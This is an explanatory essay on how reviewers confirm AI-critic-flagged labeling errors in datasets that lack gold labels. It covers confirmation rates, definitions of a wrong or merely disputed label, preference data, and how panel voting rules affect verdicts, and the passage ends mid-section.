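# Confirming critic-flagged labeling errors when no gold labels exist

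## What does it mean to confirm a flagged labeling error?

A labeling error is a wrong judgment recorded in a dataset as if it were correct. Each recorded judgment is a label. Developers train AI models on labels, and researchers score finished models against them. A label may record that a photograph shows a leopard, that a summary is faithful to its source, or that one chatbot answer is better than another. The person who gave or approved the label is the rater. Raters get tired and miss things, and large datasets have too many labels for anyone to recheck them all.

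Researchers use a critic, an AI model or algorithm, to examine labeled items and pick out labels that look wrong. Each claim that a particular label is wrong is a flag. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that an OpenAI critic found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training answers that raters had called "flawless". Critics also make mistakes, so a person, called the reviewer, has to decide whether each flag is correct. Several reviewers judging the same item form a panel, and the process of deciding whether to uphold a flag is called adjudication. Adjudication would be easy with an answer key, but usually there isn't one.

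### What counts as a label

In preference data, a rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better response. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, write each record as a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The label is the order of the two responses, and it is wrong when the rejected response is better. Their definition of bad data also includes records where the prompt or both responses are poor, and swapping the order doesn't fix those.

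Approved training answers have a simpler label, the grade. A grade of "flawless" is wrong if the answer contains a serious fault that the rater missed.

Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, also have labels, which are often reference answers. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) audited MedCalc-Bench, in which a model reads a patient's notes and computes a medical score. To produce the reference scores, GPT-4 had extracted the clinical facts and scripts had done the arithmetic.

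For coding tasks, the label is usually a test suite. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, pairs each problem with tests that fail on the old code and should pass once it is fixed, plus tests that check that nothing else broke. A solution counts as correct only if it passes all of them, so a faulty test has the same effect as a wrong answer in an answer key. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a problem whose tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions. A programmer who solves the problem but names the function differently fails. This flaw remained even though three experts had independently reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release.

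### Why there is usually no answer key

A gold label is one that everybody accepts as true without further checking. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) explain that gold labels usually come from expert consensus with extensive quality control, which is too expensive to scale to the datasets modern models need. Ye and colleagues write that "GPU hours are elastic; physician hours are not." In OpenAI's critic experiments, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience took around fifty minutes to review one coding answer and write up its faults. At that pace, reviewing 10,000 answers once would take more than 8,000 hours. Checking an existing flag may well be faster than writing a review from scratch, but it is still skilled work.

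Even with enough money, a reviewer's ruling would be another judgment of the same general kind as the original label, which was often the best judgment available when it was recorded. Ye and colleagues therefore treat a reference label as a fallible estimate of the answer a conscientious physician would give, which nobody observes directly. A later estimate can be better than an earlier one because the reviewer has more time or training, or because the critic has pointed to the right spot, but it is still fallible.

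Sometimes expert review can neither confirm nor overturn the flagged labels. For *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), three psychology experts reviewed 101 texts on which a language model disagreed with the dataset's "golden" labels. Each expert split nearly evenly between the model and the labels. Agreement among the experts was 0.20, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

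### One item from approval to ruling

Nahum and colleagues worked with datasets in which each label records whether a short text agrees with a source passage. In one example, the passage describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the short text reads "She is the nominee in 2016." The original label was "inconsistent."

The critic, a group of language models, gave a probability of 0.98 to the opposite label. Two experts then judged every item on which the models and the original label differed. They worked independently without seeing either label, then discussed the cases on which they disagreed. For this item, their judgment matched the critic's, and the label changed to "consistent".

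In outline, a rater approves a label, a critic flags it, and a reviewer or panel rules on the flag. If the reviewers reject the flag, the label stays, but if they uphold it, someone still has to decide what to do with the item. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) showed each flagged item to five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They upheld the flag when fewer than three workers found that the original label fit. They then changed the label if a majority backed the critic's alternative, and for their corrected test sets they dropped items for which no single right label emerged.

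### How critics produce flags

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) uses a classifier to estimate the probability of each class for every item, with the item left out of the training data when it is scored. The method flags an item when a class other than its given label gets a probability at least as high as the classifier's average probability for that class among items labeled with it.

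An ensemble of language models relabels the data. Nahum and colleagues used four models with four differently worded prompts and averaged the resulting probabilities. The ensemble flags an existing label when its answer differs from that label and its confidence exceeds a chosen threshold.

A third type of critic writes out a reason. OpenAI's CriticGPT, for example, quotes a passage of an answer and comments on the fault in it. In reviewing code that was supposed to open files only inside a folder called `/safedir`, CriticGPT wrote that the code checked only how the file path began, so a path to a folder with a similar name would also pass.

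A reviewer can test written reasons. In the `/safedir` case, one could do this by creating a folder called `/safedir2`. But the reasons can be false. McAleese and colleagues found that their critics invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than human reviewers did. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also contained more spurious ones.

### Three claims that a confirmation may support

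"The reviewers confirmed the flag" can mean that the original label is wrong, that the critic's reason is right, or that the critic's proposed label is right. People tend to treat these as the same claim, but they can differ widely in the data.

ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into a thousand classes, is the clearest case. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller had workers review 5,440 flagged labels from its validation set, and the workers upheld 2,916 of the flags. A majority chose the critic's class instead of the original for only 1,428 of those images. For 597 a majority saw both classes, for 293 a majority saw neither, and for 598 no majority formed. The critic's replacement won in about half of the upheld flags, or about a quarter of all flags, so overwriting all 2,916 labels with the critic's suggestions would be a mistake.

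Even when only two labels exist, upholding a flag doesn't necessarily mean the opposite label is right. The audit upheld a flag whenever fewer than three of five workers chose the original label. In the IMDB dataset, where film reviews are labeled either positive or negative, workers upheld 725 flags. A majority chose the opposite label in 173 of those cases, and the workers reached no majority on the review's sentiment in the other 552.

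In the medical audit, Ye and colleagues had physicians work out the scores for 50 of the most contested items, mostly without seeing either existing answer. The original labels matched the physicians' scores 20 percent of the time, and the recomputed labels matched 74 percent of the time. This is strong evidence against the original labels on these items and decent evidence for the recomputed ones, though a team that adopted every recomputed label would still enter a wrong score about a quarter of the time. Only one physician scored each item, so some of the mismatches may be the physician's errors.

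Reviewers need to check the critic's reason separately from the label. *Judging the Justification* (2026) describes an AI judge comparing two solutions to a travel-time problem. One solution correctly gives about 6.62 hours, while the other makes a unit conversion error and gives five minutes. The judge picked the correct solution in both of two sampled judgments, but it identified the conversion error in only one. In the other, it called the five-minute figure factually correct and based its preference largely on presentation. If a rater had preferred the five-minute solution, either judgment would have produced a valid flag, and a reviewer asked only "is the label wrong?" would have upheld both.

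In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the reasons 19 language models gave for preferences with those human experts had given for the same preferences. In one example, the task was to write advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The experts faulted the losing response for leaving out the product name and exceeding the limit, among other things. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the same winner but praised its emojis and layout, and matched none of the experts' four points. On average, even the best models recovered only about 40 percent of the human reasons. A model can score low by giving true reasons that the experts did not mention, so this does not mean that 60 percent of the models' reasons were false.

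Which claim matters depends on how the flagged error will be used. Deleting a bad item only requires knowing that its label is wrong, but overwriting the label requires the replacement to be right. Anyone who plans to rewrite the rater instructions based on a critic's complaints, or to trust those complaints on new data, should care a good deal about the critic's reasons.

### The quantities in an audit

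In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 labels, a critic flags 1,000, and reviewers rule on every flag. They uphold 500, which here means only that they judged those labels wrong.

The flag rate f is the share of all labels that the critic flags, here 0.10. The confirmation rate c is the share of adjudicated flags that the reviewers uphold, here 0.50. Anyone can calculate both rates directly from the records.

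What one would like to know is different. Let p be the true error share among flagged labels, and u the error share among unflagged labels, those the critic passed over. The true error rate e is the share of all labels that are wrong. Since every label is either flagged or unflagged,

e = f·p + (1 − f)·u

which for this dataset is e = 0.1·p + 0.9·u. The audit supplies the coefficients and neither of the unknowns.

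| | Labels | Judged wrong by reviewers | Judged right by reviewers | Really wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | unknown (1,000 × p) |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | no review | no review | unknown (9,000 × u) |
| All | 10,000 | incomplete | incomplete | unknown (10,000 × e) |

Using c as the value of p is correct only if reviewers never err or their errors cancel. Two more quantities describe how reviewers err. Reviewer sensitivity, Se, is the probability that adjudication upholds a claim of error when the label is wrong. Reviewer specificity, Sp, is the probability that adjudication rejects the claim when the label is right.

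Suppose 600 of the 1,000 flagged labels are really wrong. Reviewers with Se = 0.75 and Sp = 0.875 uphold 450 of those flags, plus 50 of the 400 flags against correct labels, for a total of 500. Now suppose only 400 are really wrong, and reviewers have Se = 0.95 and Sp = 0.80. They uphold 380 flags correctly and 120 incorrectly, which is again 500. The number of upheld flags is the same, but p, the share of flagged labels that are really wrong, is 0.6 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. Statistical corrections exist, but they require knowing Se and Sp, which are hard to estimate without gold labels.

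OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified, in which an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 of them broken. Experienced engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken. The confirmation rate is therefore 70 percent or 87 percent, depending on who reviewed the tasks. If both groups meant the same thing by "broken", there was only one true rate, p, and at least one of these two figures is wrong. The reviews also differed on why tasks were broken. In 74 percent of cases, the engineers' judgments overlapped with the agents' on the categories of fault that the agents had named.

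We also can't assume that p stays the same from one dataset to the next. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) uses model flags to direct human relabeling in two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas. The strategy relies on the models rarely flagging a correct formula, and the paper recommends testing that assumption on a small calibration set for each new dataset or model.

The other gap concerns the 9,000 labels that no reviewer looked at. Suppose the reviewers are perfect, so p really is 0.5 and the flagged part contains 500 errors. If u is zero, the dataset's error rate is 5 percent. If u is 0.05, there are another 450 errors among the unflagged labels and the rate is 9.5 percent. The 1,000 rulings are equally consistent with both rates, because a critic can be right about half of what it flags and still miss most of the errors.

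Published audits handle the empty row differently. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller reviewed only flagged labels and presented their average error rate of 3.3 percent across ten datasets as a lower bound. Nahum and colleagues treated the original label as gold wherever their ensemble agreed with it. This sets u to zero by definition, so the count misses any error that the rater and the language models share.

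## When is a label wrong, and when is it only disputed?

A confirmation rate depends on what the reviewers count as a wrong label. Some flagged labels are plain mistakes. Others are one of two defensible answers, or the least bad answer to a broken question, but a reviewer who may only answer "right" or "wrong" still has to pick one. Auditors should define "wrong" before the review starts, because the same votes can produce twice the confirmation rate under a different definition.

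### Possible rulings on a flag

If the original label doesn't fit and exactly one other label does, the original is a clear error and the team can overwrite it. Other items have several acceptable labels. For example, a photograph of a desk may show both a keyboard and a mouse, and if the dataset allows only one class per image, either label is acceptable. An item may also have no acceptable label, as when a photograph shows a stapler and the dataset has no class for staplers.

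An item is defective or unanswerable if no labeler could get it right, such as a medical calculation whose patient notes leave out a value the formula needs. Finally, reasonable disagreement occurs when competent people understand the item and the instructions but still choose different labels. Each of them accepts only their own answer, unlike the reviewers of the desk photograph, who would each accept either class because the item has several acceptable labels.

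Reasonable disagreement is hard to tell from carelessness, but annotators' reasons for their labels can help. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a collection of social media posts in which annotators also highlighted the words behind their choice of label. On posts near the boundary between "hateful" and "offensive", annotators who chose different labels highlighted much the same words. Their average overlap was 0.586 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.568 for annotators who chose the same label, a difference well within chance. Different thresholds for "hateful" explain such splits better than careless reading does, although an annotator could highlight the right words and still misunderstand the definition of hate speech.

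An item can have both a wrong label and an ambiguous sentence. The reviewers in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* counted these problems separately, and called a sentence ambiguous if it had more than one defensible, non-equivalent formula once the symbols were fixed. Of 100 MALLS items, 42 had a wrong formula and 51 had an ambiguous sentence, with 19 in both groups. The share of bad items is therefore 23 percent if only wrong formulas for unambiguous sentences count, 42 percent if all wrong formulas count, and 74 percent if ambiguity counts too. In FOLIO, the same three definitions give 29, 43 and 47 percent. The two reviewers also found ambiguity somewhat harder to agree on, initially differing about it on 13 percent of MALLS items, compared with 7 percent for correctness.

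Measured accuracy also depends on whether partially correct labels count as right. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports a manual check of 216 cases in which a language model had marked a stretch of text and explained what was wrong with it. The checkers could rule each case correct, partially correct, wrong category, incorrect or undecidable. They ruled 49.5 percent correct and another 9.2 percent partially correct, so the share counted as right rises from about half to 58.7 percent if partially correct cases are included.

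### One set of votes, four confirmation rates

The Mechanical Turk audit by Northcutt and colleagues became a model for later work, and its published counts show how the definition of a label error affects the results. Confident learning flagged labels in ten test sets of images, text and audio. Workers checked every flag in eight sets and a random sample of flags in the two largest. For each item, they saw typical examples of the original class and the critic's proposed class, then said whether the item belonged to the original class, the critic's class, both or neither.

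Workers upheld an average of 51 percent of flags across the ten datasets. The rate ranged from 15 percent for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 90 percent for AudioSet, a set of sound clips.

This audit keeps the original label only if it gets at least three of the five votes, even if the critic's alternative gets none. Votes for "both" don't count toward the three, although the workers who cast them did see the original class. The table starts with the narrowest definition of a wrong label and adds one group of images at a time, always out of the same 5,440 ImageNet flags.

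| What counts as a wrong label in ImageNet | Flags upheld | Confirmation rate |
|---|---|---|
| A majority chose the critic's class instead | 1,428 | 26% |
| Also count images where a majority saw neither class (293) | 1,721 | 32% |
| Also count images where a majority saw both classes (597) | 2,318 | 43% |
| Also count images with no majority (598), as the audit did | 2,916 | 54% |

The 26 percent figure is the relevant one for overwriting labels. The 54 percent figure suits a team that wants every test item to have exactly one answer that most people accept. Quoting it as the share of cases in which the critic was right and the rater was wrong would be misleading.

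The definition can also change which dataset the critic appears to do worst on. In 20news, a set of newsgroup posts sorted by topic, workers upheld 82 of 93 flags, or 88 percent. They agreed on the critic's topic for only 22, or 24 percent, slightly below the ImageNet figure.

Northcutt and colleagues used a narrower definition when they tested how label errors affect comparisons between models. Among the items they kept, they counted a label as wrong only if workers agreed on a correction. By that definition, about 2.9 percent of the remaining ImageNet labels are wrong, half the 5.8 percent they report elsewhere. They note that a correction can be wrong even when all five workers agree on it, so the narrower count still includes some mistakes.

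### When the label is a preference

Most disputes about a photograph's label could be settled by looking at the object itself, but preference data often has nothing comparable to check. Two answers can be equally good, or good in different ways, and the rater still has to pick one.

A critic can flag more labels when an auditor reads more into a preference than the rater expressed. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, audited datasets used to train harmless chatbots. Their critic flags a text when its label clashes with the labels of similar texts. One dataset, from the AI company Anthropic, records which of two conversations is more harmless. The team first split the pairs, labeling the better conversation "harmless" and the other "harmful", and the critic flagged 15.11 percent of the labels. When the team kept the pairs together and asked only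 whether the order was right, it flagged 5.4 percent.

The two runs aren't perfectly comparable, because the split version also contained extra items made from single responses. Still, the paper attributes the poor quality of the split labels mainly to the splitting. When both conversations in a pair are harmful, the split labels the less harmful one "harmless". The team estimated that, after the split, harmful and harmless texts were equally likely (49.8 percent) to be labeled "harmful". The raters didn't make these mistakes, since they only said which conversation was worse. The paper adds that ranking two harmful conversations, or two safe ones, can be subjective, so part of the 5.4 percent may also be disagreement.

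The same audit contains a less obvious mismatch in Civil Comments, a collection of online comments. The team labeled a comment toxic if at least 30 percent of annotators had called it toxic, and non-toxic otherwise. In-house annotators then checked 1,000 flagged comments and upheld 415 of the flags. But a reviewer's own judgment of a comment doesn't refute either label, since some of the original annotators may have called a "non-toxic" comment toxic, and most may have found a "toxic" one harmless. People who apply an ordinary sense of "toxic" will reject many labels that are correct under the 30 percent rule. This could help explain why reviewers upheld only 342 of the 903 proposed changes to "toxic" (38 percent), but 73 of the 97 proposed changes to "non-toxic" (75 percent).

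### Three standards for a wrong preference

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot to explain, for a nine-year-old, how long sunlight takes to reach the Earth. Answer A gives the right time, a little over eight minutes, but in a dense paragraph that few nine-year-olds would follow. Answer B explains it very well but says eighteen minutes. The instructions tell raters to choose the more helpful answer, and the rater chooses B. A critic flags the label because B's time is wrong.

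If a preference label is wrong only when it breaks the written guideline, the flag can't be confirmed, because the guideline has no rule for weighing a wrong number against a clear explanation. If the guideline had a rule that an answer with a factual error may never beat an answer without one, the flag would be correct. This standard is fair to raters, who can only follow the instructions they have, but it can't settle cases where the instructions rely on very vague terms such as "helpful".

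*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) applies a minimal rule of this kind, which requires only that a record not contradict itself. If annotators graded the chosen answer "normal" and the rejected answer "good", the record is an error. If two annotators both grade the chosen answer "good" but one grades the rejected answer "normal" and the other "bad", they only disagree. If a rater graded B "good" and A "normal", the record would pass this test despite the wrong number in B.

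A different standard treats the label as wrong if the preferred answer contains a checkable mistake. The Sun is about 150 million kilometers away and light travels 300,000 kilometers a second, so the journey takes about 500 seconds and the critic is right. Reviewers can decide this without asking the rater anything or defining "helpful". But an answer can be wrong in one detail and still be the better one. If A had named the wrong astronomer in its dense paragraph, a preference for either answer would be wrong under this standard. Reviewers could require the mistake to be serious enough to reverse the choice, but then they would again have to weigh accuracy against clarity.

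Under the remaining standard, a label is wrong if the rater would reverse it on reflection. Someone shows the rater the wrong number. If the rater had missed it and now prefers A, the label was an error. If the rater replies that a parent can easily correct one number but can't easily rewrite a bad explanation, the label records a real preference and should stay. Two raters could therefore give the same pair the same label, and only one of those labels would be ruled an error. This standard comes closest to what preference data should contain, but the auditor has to find the rater again, and people don't always admit mistakes.

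When the rater can't be asked, a record of what they read may help. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) describes preference data collected with a mouse-tracking interface that records which parts of the prompt and responses a rater read. A rater who never reached the sentence that mentions the eighteen minutes probably missed the error rather than forgave it. The paper proposes using these records to separate differing opinions from low confidence and poor work.

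Everyone in the sunlight example agrees on the facts, but the flag fails under one standard, succeeds under another, and depends on the rater under the third. The checkable-mistake standard is probably the most practical for auditing a critic, as long as the auditors report that "the preferred answer contained an error" rather than that "the rater preferred the wrong answer".

### Asking annotators to judge their own labels

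In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested the reflection standard on 500 natural language inference items. In this task, annotators read a premise and decide whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). Four annotators labeled every item, with the option of choosing several labels, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, each annotator saw everyone's labels and reasons without names and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if none of the people who had given it still stood by their reason.

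In one item, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction because the price given was 5 or 6 cents, not $5. On a second reading, this annotator rejected that reason, presumably because a lowest price doesn't rule out a high one, but two of the other three annotators accepted it. Whether the label counts as an error therefore depends on whether the test is its author's second judgment or the majority view of the other annotators.

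The number of errors depends on who judges the labels. The annotators had given 878 different labels across the 500 items. They judged 129 of their own labels (15 percent) to be errors, while their peers judged 236 (27 percent) to be errors. Peers were usually stricter, especially about neutral labels. They rejected 153 reasons for neutral, 92 of which the annotators who wrote them still defended. The items came from a pool on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so nobody should expect rates this high in ordinary data. Even after the annotators had withdrawn the labels they considered errors, the items had 1.5 acceptable labels on average, so most of the variation was not error in the annotators' own judgment.

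Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalyzed these data with two definitions of error. When an error meant a departure from the consensus label, the odds of error were about nine times as high for ambiguous items as for other items. When it meant that annotators rejected their own label, the odds were 0.68 times as high. So an auditor who uses consensus will find errors concentrated on ambiguous items, even though annotators are, if anything, more likely to stand by their answers there. Part of the ninefold difference comes from the method, because the team identified ambiguous items from the annotations themselves.

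The reanalysis also suggests that self-reported error rates depend heavily on who is reporting, which is a weakness of self-review. In the simplest consensus model, error rates varied far more between items than between annotators. In the self-review model, they varied mainly between annotators and hardly at all between items, though this estimate is rough because there were only four annotators.

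The more recent *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) replaces the annotators with language models, which write reasons for every label they can justify and then score each reason from 0 to 1. It treats a label as an error if all its reasons score below a threshold. The models produced reasons for nearly all three labels on every item, whereas the human annotators had used 1.76 labels on average. The scores also depended on how the reasons were presented. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B gave its reasons an average score of 0.85 when it scored them one at a time, but 0.65 when it was given all its reasons for an item together.

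Raising the threshold to about 0.8 generally brought the remaining labels closer to the votes of 100 crowdworkers, and going higher made the match worse. For predicting how people's labels are distributed, removing the errors that models had found from the training data also gave better results than removing the errors that humans had found. These results are useful for cleaning data, but they don't show that the deleted labels were mistakes, and the number of "errors" still depends on the chosen threshold.

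### Why a vote can't identify reasonable disagreement

An even split between A and B on a preference pair can arise in different ways. Every rater may be unsure and answer at random each time. Half may firmly prefer A while the other half firmly prefer B. Or everyone may think the answers are equally good and pick at random because the form has no tie option. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these situations, no matter how many votes one collects.

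Asking the same people twice helps. Let D_diff be the probability that two different raters disagree about the pair, and D_same the probability that one rater gives different answers on two occasions. The paper shows that

D_diff − D_same = τ/2

where τ measures lasting disagreement between people and here runs from 0 to 1. If everyone answers at random, both probabilities are one half and τ is 0. If there are two firm camps, different raters still disagree half the time but nobody changes their answer, so τ is 1. The hidden tie also gives τ = 0, which makes it look like random noise, but a "no preference" button would expose it immediately. An auditor needs both the repeated question and the extra button to separate all three.

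The proof assumes that a rater's two answers are independent apart from that person's stable views. If a rater remembered the first answer and repeated it, noise would look like a stable view. The team also tested the method only on simulated data. Still, the result is a good reason not to settle flagged preferences by having a panel vote A or B once. A 3–2 vote could mean that the original label was a slip, that the panel members hold two opposing views, or that A and B were about equally good.

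Many existing datasets can't support even the simpler comparisons. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares crowdworkers with experts in MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 pairs. It could not do the same for PRISM, which assigns each conversation to a single participant, or for HelpSteer2, which publishes combined scores without identifying who gave them. Even in MultiPref, someone has to decide whether the crowd or the experts set the standard of correctness. *Whose Gold?* set its decision rules in a dated plan before each run, which is a sensible precaution for audits of flags too.

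### Should ambiguity count as a defect?

There is a good case for counting ambiguity as a labeling error when a benchmark has one reference answer, because a model that gives a different, equally defensible answer loses a point. After the reviewers of FOLIO had corrected its formulas, Google's Gemma 4 scored 74.2 percent on all items and 82.7 percent on the unambiguous ones. Ambiguous sentences may also be harder for other reasons, but some of this gap probably comes from right answers that didn't match the reference. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) goes further and classifies ambiguity as a separate source of annotation error. It calls this error systematic and largely unavoidable, unlike the random errors made by tired or badly trained annotators.

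Raters can disagree without any of them being wrong. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objects to the assumption that every item has one true label, since people also differ because a question is subjective or has several plausible answers. A dataset that drops those items, or overwrites them with the majority view, misrepresents what people think. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise if clearer instructions or more attention would remove it, and as signal that researchers should record if it comes from people's beliefs and experiences.

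If every disputed label counts as an error, a critic can get a high confirmation rate by flagging hard items. Reviewers will split on many of them, leaving the original label without a majority, and the audit will count those labels as confirmed errors even though nobody made a mistake. This broad definition rewards a critic for finding hard items, which is useful but is a different skill from finding labeling errors.

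An ambiguous question with a single answer key is a defect in the test, and a maintainer should fix or drop it. It isn't the rater's error, though, and shouldn't count as one when the aim is to measure how often the critic catches mistakes. In preference data for training, a stable difference of opinion is a defect only if the developer has decided in advance whose opinion the model should follow. Reviewers don't have to agree on what makes a label true. If they record which ruling applies to each flag, instead of only yes or no, other people can recompute the confirmation rate under the definition they need.

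## How do expert panels reach a verdict, and what does their agreement show?

A panel's verdict depends on how it combines its reviewers' opinions as well as on who the reviewers are. If five reviewers split three to two over a flagged label, they may uphold the flag, reject it, discuss it or pass it to someone else, depending on the procedure. Reviewer sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) therefore describe the whole procedure, including how the votes are combined.

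### From separate votes to one ruling

Panelists usually vote independently first, each recording a judgment before hearing anyone else's. The two experts in the study by Nahum and colleagues received the items in random order and scored each from 0 (inconsistent) to 1 (consistent).

A panel needs a rule for combining its votes. Under majority rule, a panel of five upholds a flag if at least three reviewers do. Under an any-objection rule, one vote against the label is enough. Nahum and colleagues applied both rules to crowdworkers, with three workers per item. Under their "Strict" version, a text was labeled inconsistent if any worker found it so. The any-objection rule suits errors that are easy to miss but obvious once someone points them out, such as a wrong date deep in a long summary. It works badly for questions of taste, because someone will nearly always object.

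Split votes need a rule too. Northcutt and colleagues, for example, counted a panel without a majority against the original label.

Some panels discuss their disagreements. In the Nahum study, discussion resolved nearly all of them, and the few that remained may reflect real differences in interpretation.

A panel can also escalate an item to other people. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) describes how FELM, a benchmark of factual errors in chatbot text, had an adjudicator above the annotators and a "super adjudicator" above that. Split votes are the natural ones to escalate. In *SynthAVE* (2026), experts checked 400 majority rulings that a panel of 21 language models had made on e-commerce data. They overturned 12 of the roughly 300 split rulings and none of the roughly 100 unanimous ones, although a true error rate of up to about 3 percent could easily produce no errors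 in a sample that small. Other auditors send every disputed item to a second team, as OpenAI did with its engineers for SWE-Bench Pro.

### What the voting rule does to true and false claims

Suppose five reviewers rule on each flag independently. When the label is right, each of them wrongly upholds the flag 10 percent of the time. When the label is wrong, each correctly upholds it 60 percent of the time. If q is the chance that one reviewer upholds a flag, the chance that at least k of the five do so is

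P(at least k) = Σ C(5, j) · q^j · (1 − q)^(5 − j), summed from j = k to 5

where C(5, j) is the number of ways to pick j reviewers out of five. For a false claim under majority rule, this gives 10 · 0.001 · 0.81 + 5 · 0.0001 · 0.9 + 0.00001, or about 0.0086.

| Votes needed to uphold the flag | False claims upheld | True claims upheld |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (any objection) | 41% | 99% |
| 2 | 8% | 91% |
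| 3 (majority) | 0.9% | 68% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 34% |
| 5 (unanimous) | 0.001% | 8% |

Majority rule nearly eliminates false confirmations, but it catches only 68 percent of real errors, slightly more than the 60 percent that one reviewer catches alone. If each reviewer caught only 40 percent of real errors, a majority of five would catch 32 percent, fewer than any one reviewer would catch alone. This could easily happen with subtle errors, which most reviewers miss.

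The choice of rule also changes the confirmation rate c. Suppose 500 of 1,000 flags are correct, so p, the true share of errors among flagged labels, is 0.5. The panel upholds about 35 percent of the flags under majority rule, 70 percent under the any-objection rule, and just under 50 percent if it requires two votes. The two-vote rate is close to p only because the panel's 41 false confirmations offset most of the 44 errors it misses.

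All of this assumes that the reviewers err independently. Suppose instead that they share a misconception that affects 5 percent of correct labels, such as an outdated rule about a drug dose. On those labels, all five always uphold the false claim, and on the other 95 percent they err independently as before. Under majority rule, the chance of upholding a false claim becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.058

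which is nearly seven times the earlier figure. A single reviewer with the same misconception would uphold 14.5 percent of false claims, a panel of three 7.7 percent, and a panel of eleven 5.03 percent. However many reviewers join, the rate never drops below 5 percent, and even requiring a unanimous vote doesn't help.

The 5 percent refers to all correct labels, but a critic doesn't flag correct labels at random. If the critic learned the same outdated rule as the panel, its false flags will cluster on the labels the panel gets wrong, and the panel could uphold much more than 5 percent of those flags.

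The same limit appears in the theory of juries. Under Condorcet's classical jury theorem, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows, provided that the jurors vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, object that jurors, like the members of many expert panels, all see the same evidence. A larger jury reads that evidence better, but its probability of being right approaches only the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. For instance, if a patient's notes contain a typing error, having more physicians read the same notes won't fix it.

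### Two experts and four datasets

Nahum and colleagues report enough detail to calculate how often a panel confirmed a critic's flags. They took 160 items from each of four datasets and counted every disagreement between the models and the original label as a candidate error. An ensemble of GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2, each with four prompts, disagreed with 17.5 to 39.4 percent of the labels, and the experts found 6.2 to 21.2 percent of all labels wrong. Because the experts reviewed only the disputed items and each item had only two possible labels, dividing the share judged wrong by the share disputed gives the confirmation rate.

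| Dataset | Task | Flag rate | Labels judged wrong | Confirmation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC | Fact verification | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

Overall, the experts upheld 84 of 182 flags, or 46 percent. The rates for individual datasets are rough. VitaminC, for example, had only 28 flags, and the 95 percent confidence interval for its confirmation rate runs from about 30 to 64 percent. Still, the difference between the rates for BEGIN and PAWS is too large to be explained by chance, even though both had the same critic and experts.

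In these figures, a disagreement counts as a flag even when the models were barely sure of their answer. When Nahum and colleagues grouped the disputed items by the models' confidence, the experts sided with the models more often as confidence rose. Above 95 percent confidence, more than two-thirds of the flagged labels were errors. At lower confidence, the experts sometimes sided with the models less than half the time, although they still found wrong labels there. A confirmation rate therefore means little unless the confidence threshold is also known. An auditor could raise the rate from 46 percent to over 67 percent by discarding the less confident flags, but would lose the real errors among them.

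Both experts were authors of the study. Hiding the labels from them was a good safeguard against favoring the models, but the rulings still depend on how these two people read the guidelines. They agreed on 75.7 percent of items before discussion and 93.2 percent afterwards, which suggests that about one ruling in four depended on the discussion. These figures cover 222 items, more than the 182 flags in the table, so the two sets can't be exactly the same.

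The share of items that crowdworkers labeled "consistent" depended heavily on the voting rule. Three workers judged each of 400 items, and under majority rule 75.8 percent came out as "consistent". The published vote counts imply that all three chose "consistent" for only 36.4 percent, the share that would keep this label under the Strict rule. The Strict share is much closer to the original datasets' average of 36.5 percent, but the totals can match even when many individual labels are wrong, and the workers' votes agreed only slightly more often than chance would produce.

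### Medical experts and fact-checkers

Reviewers' professions can matter too. Cecil and Freedman collected chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, and split each answer into sections at the line breaks. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers judged whether the sections contained errors. GPT-5, acting as the critic, then checked the same sections.

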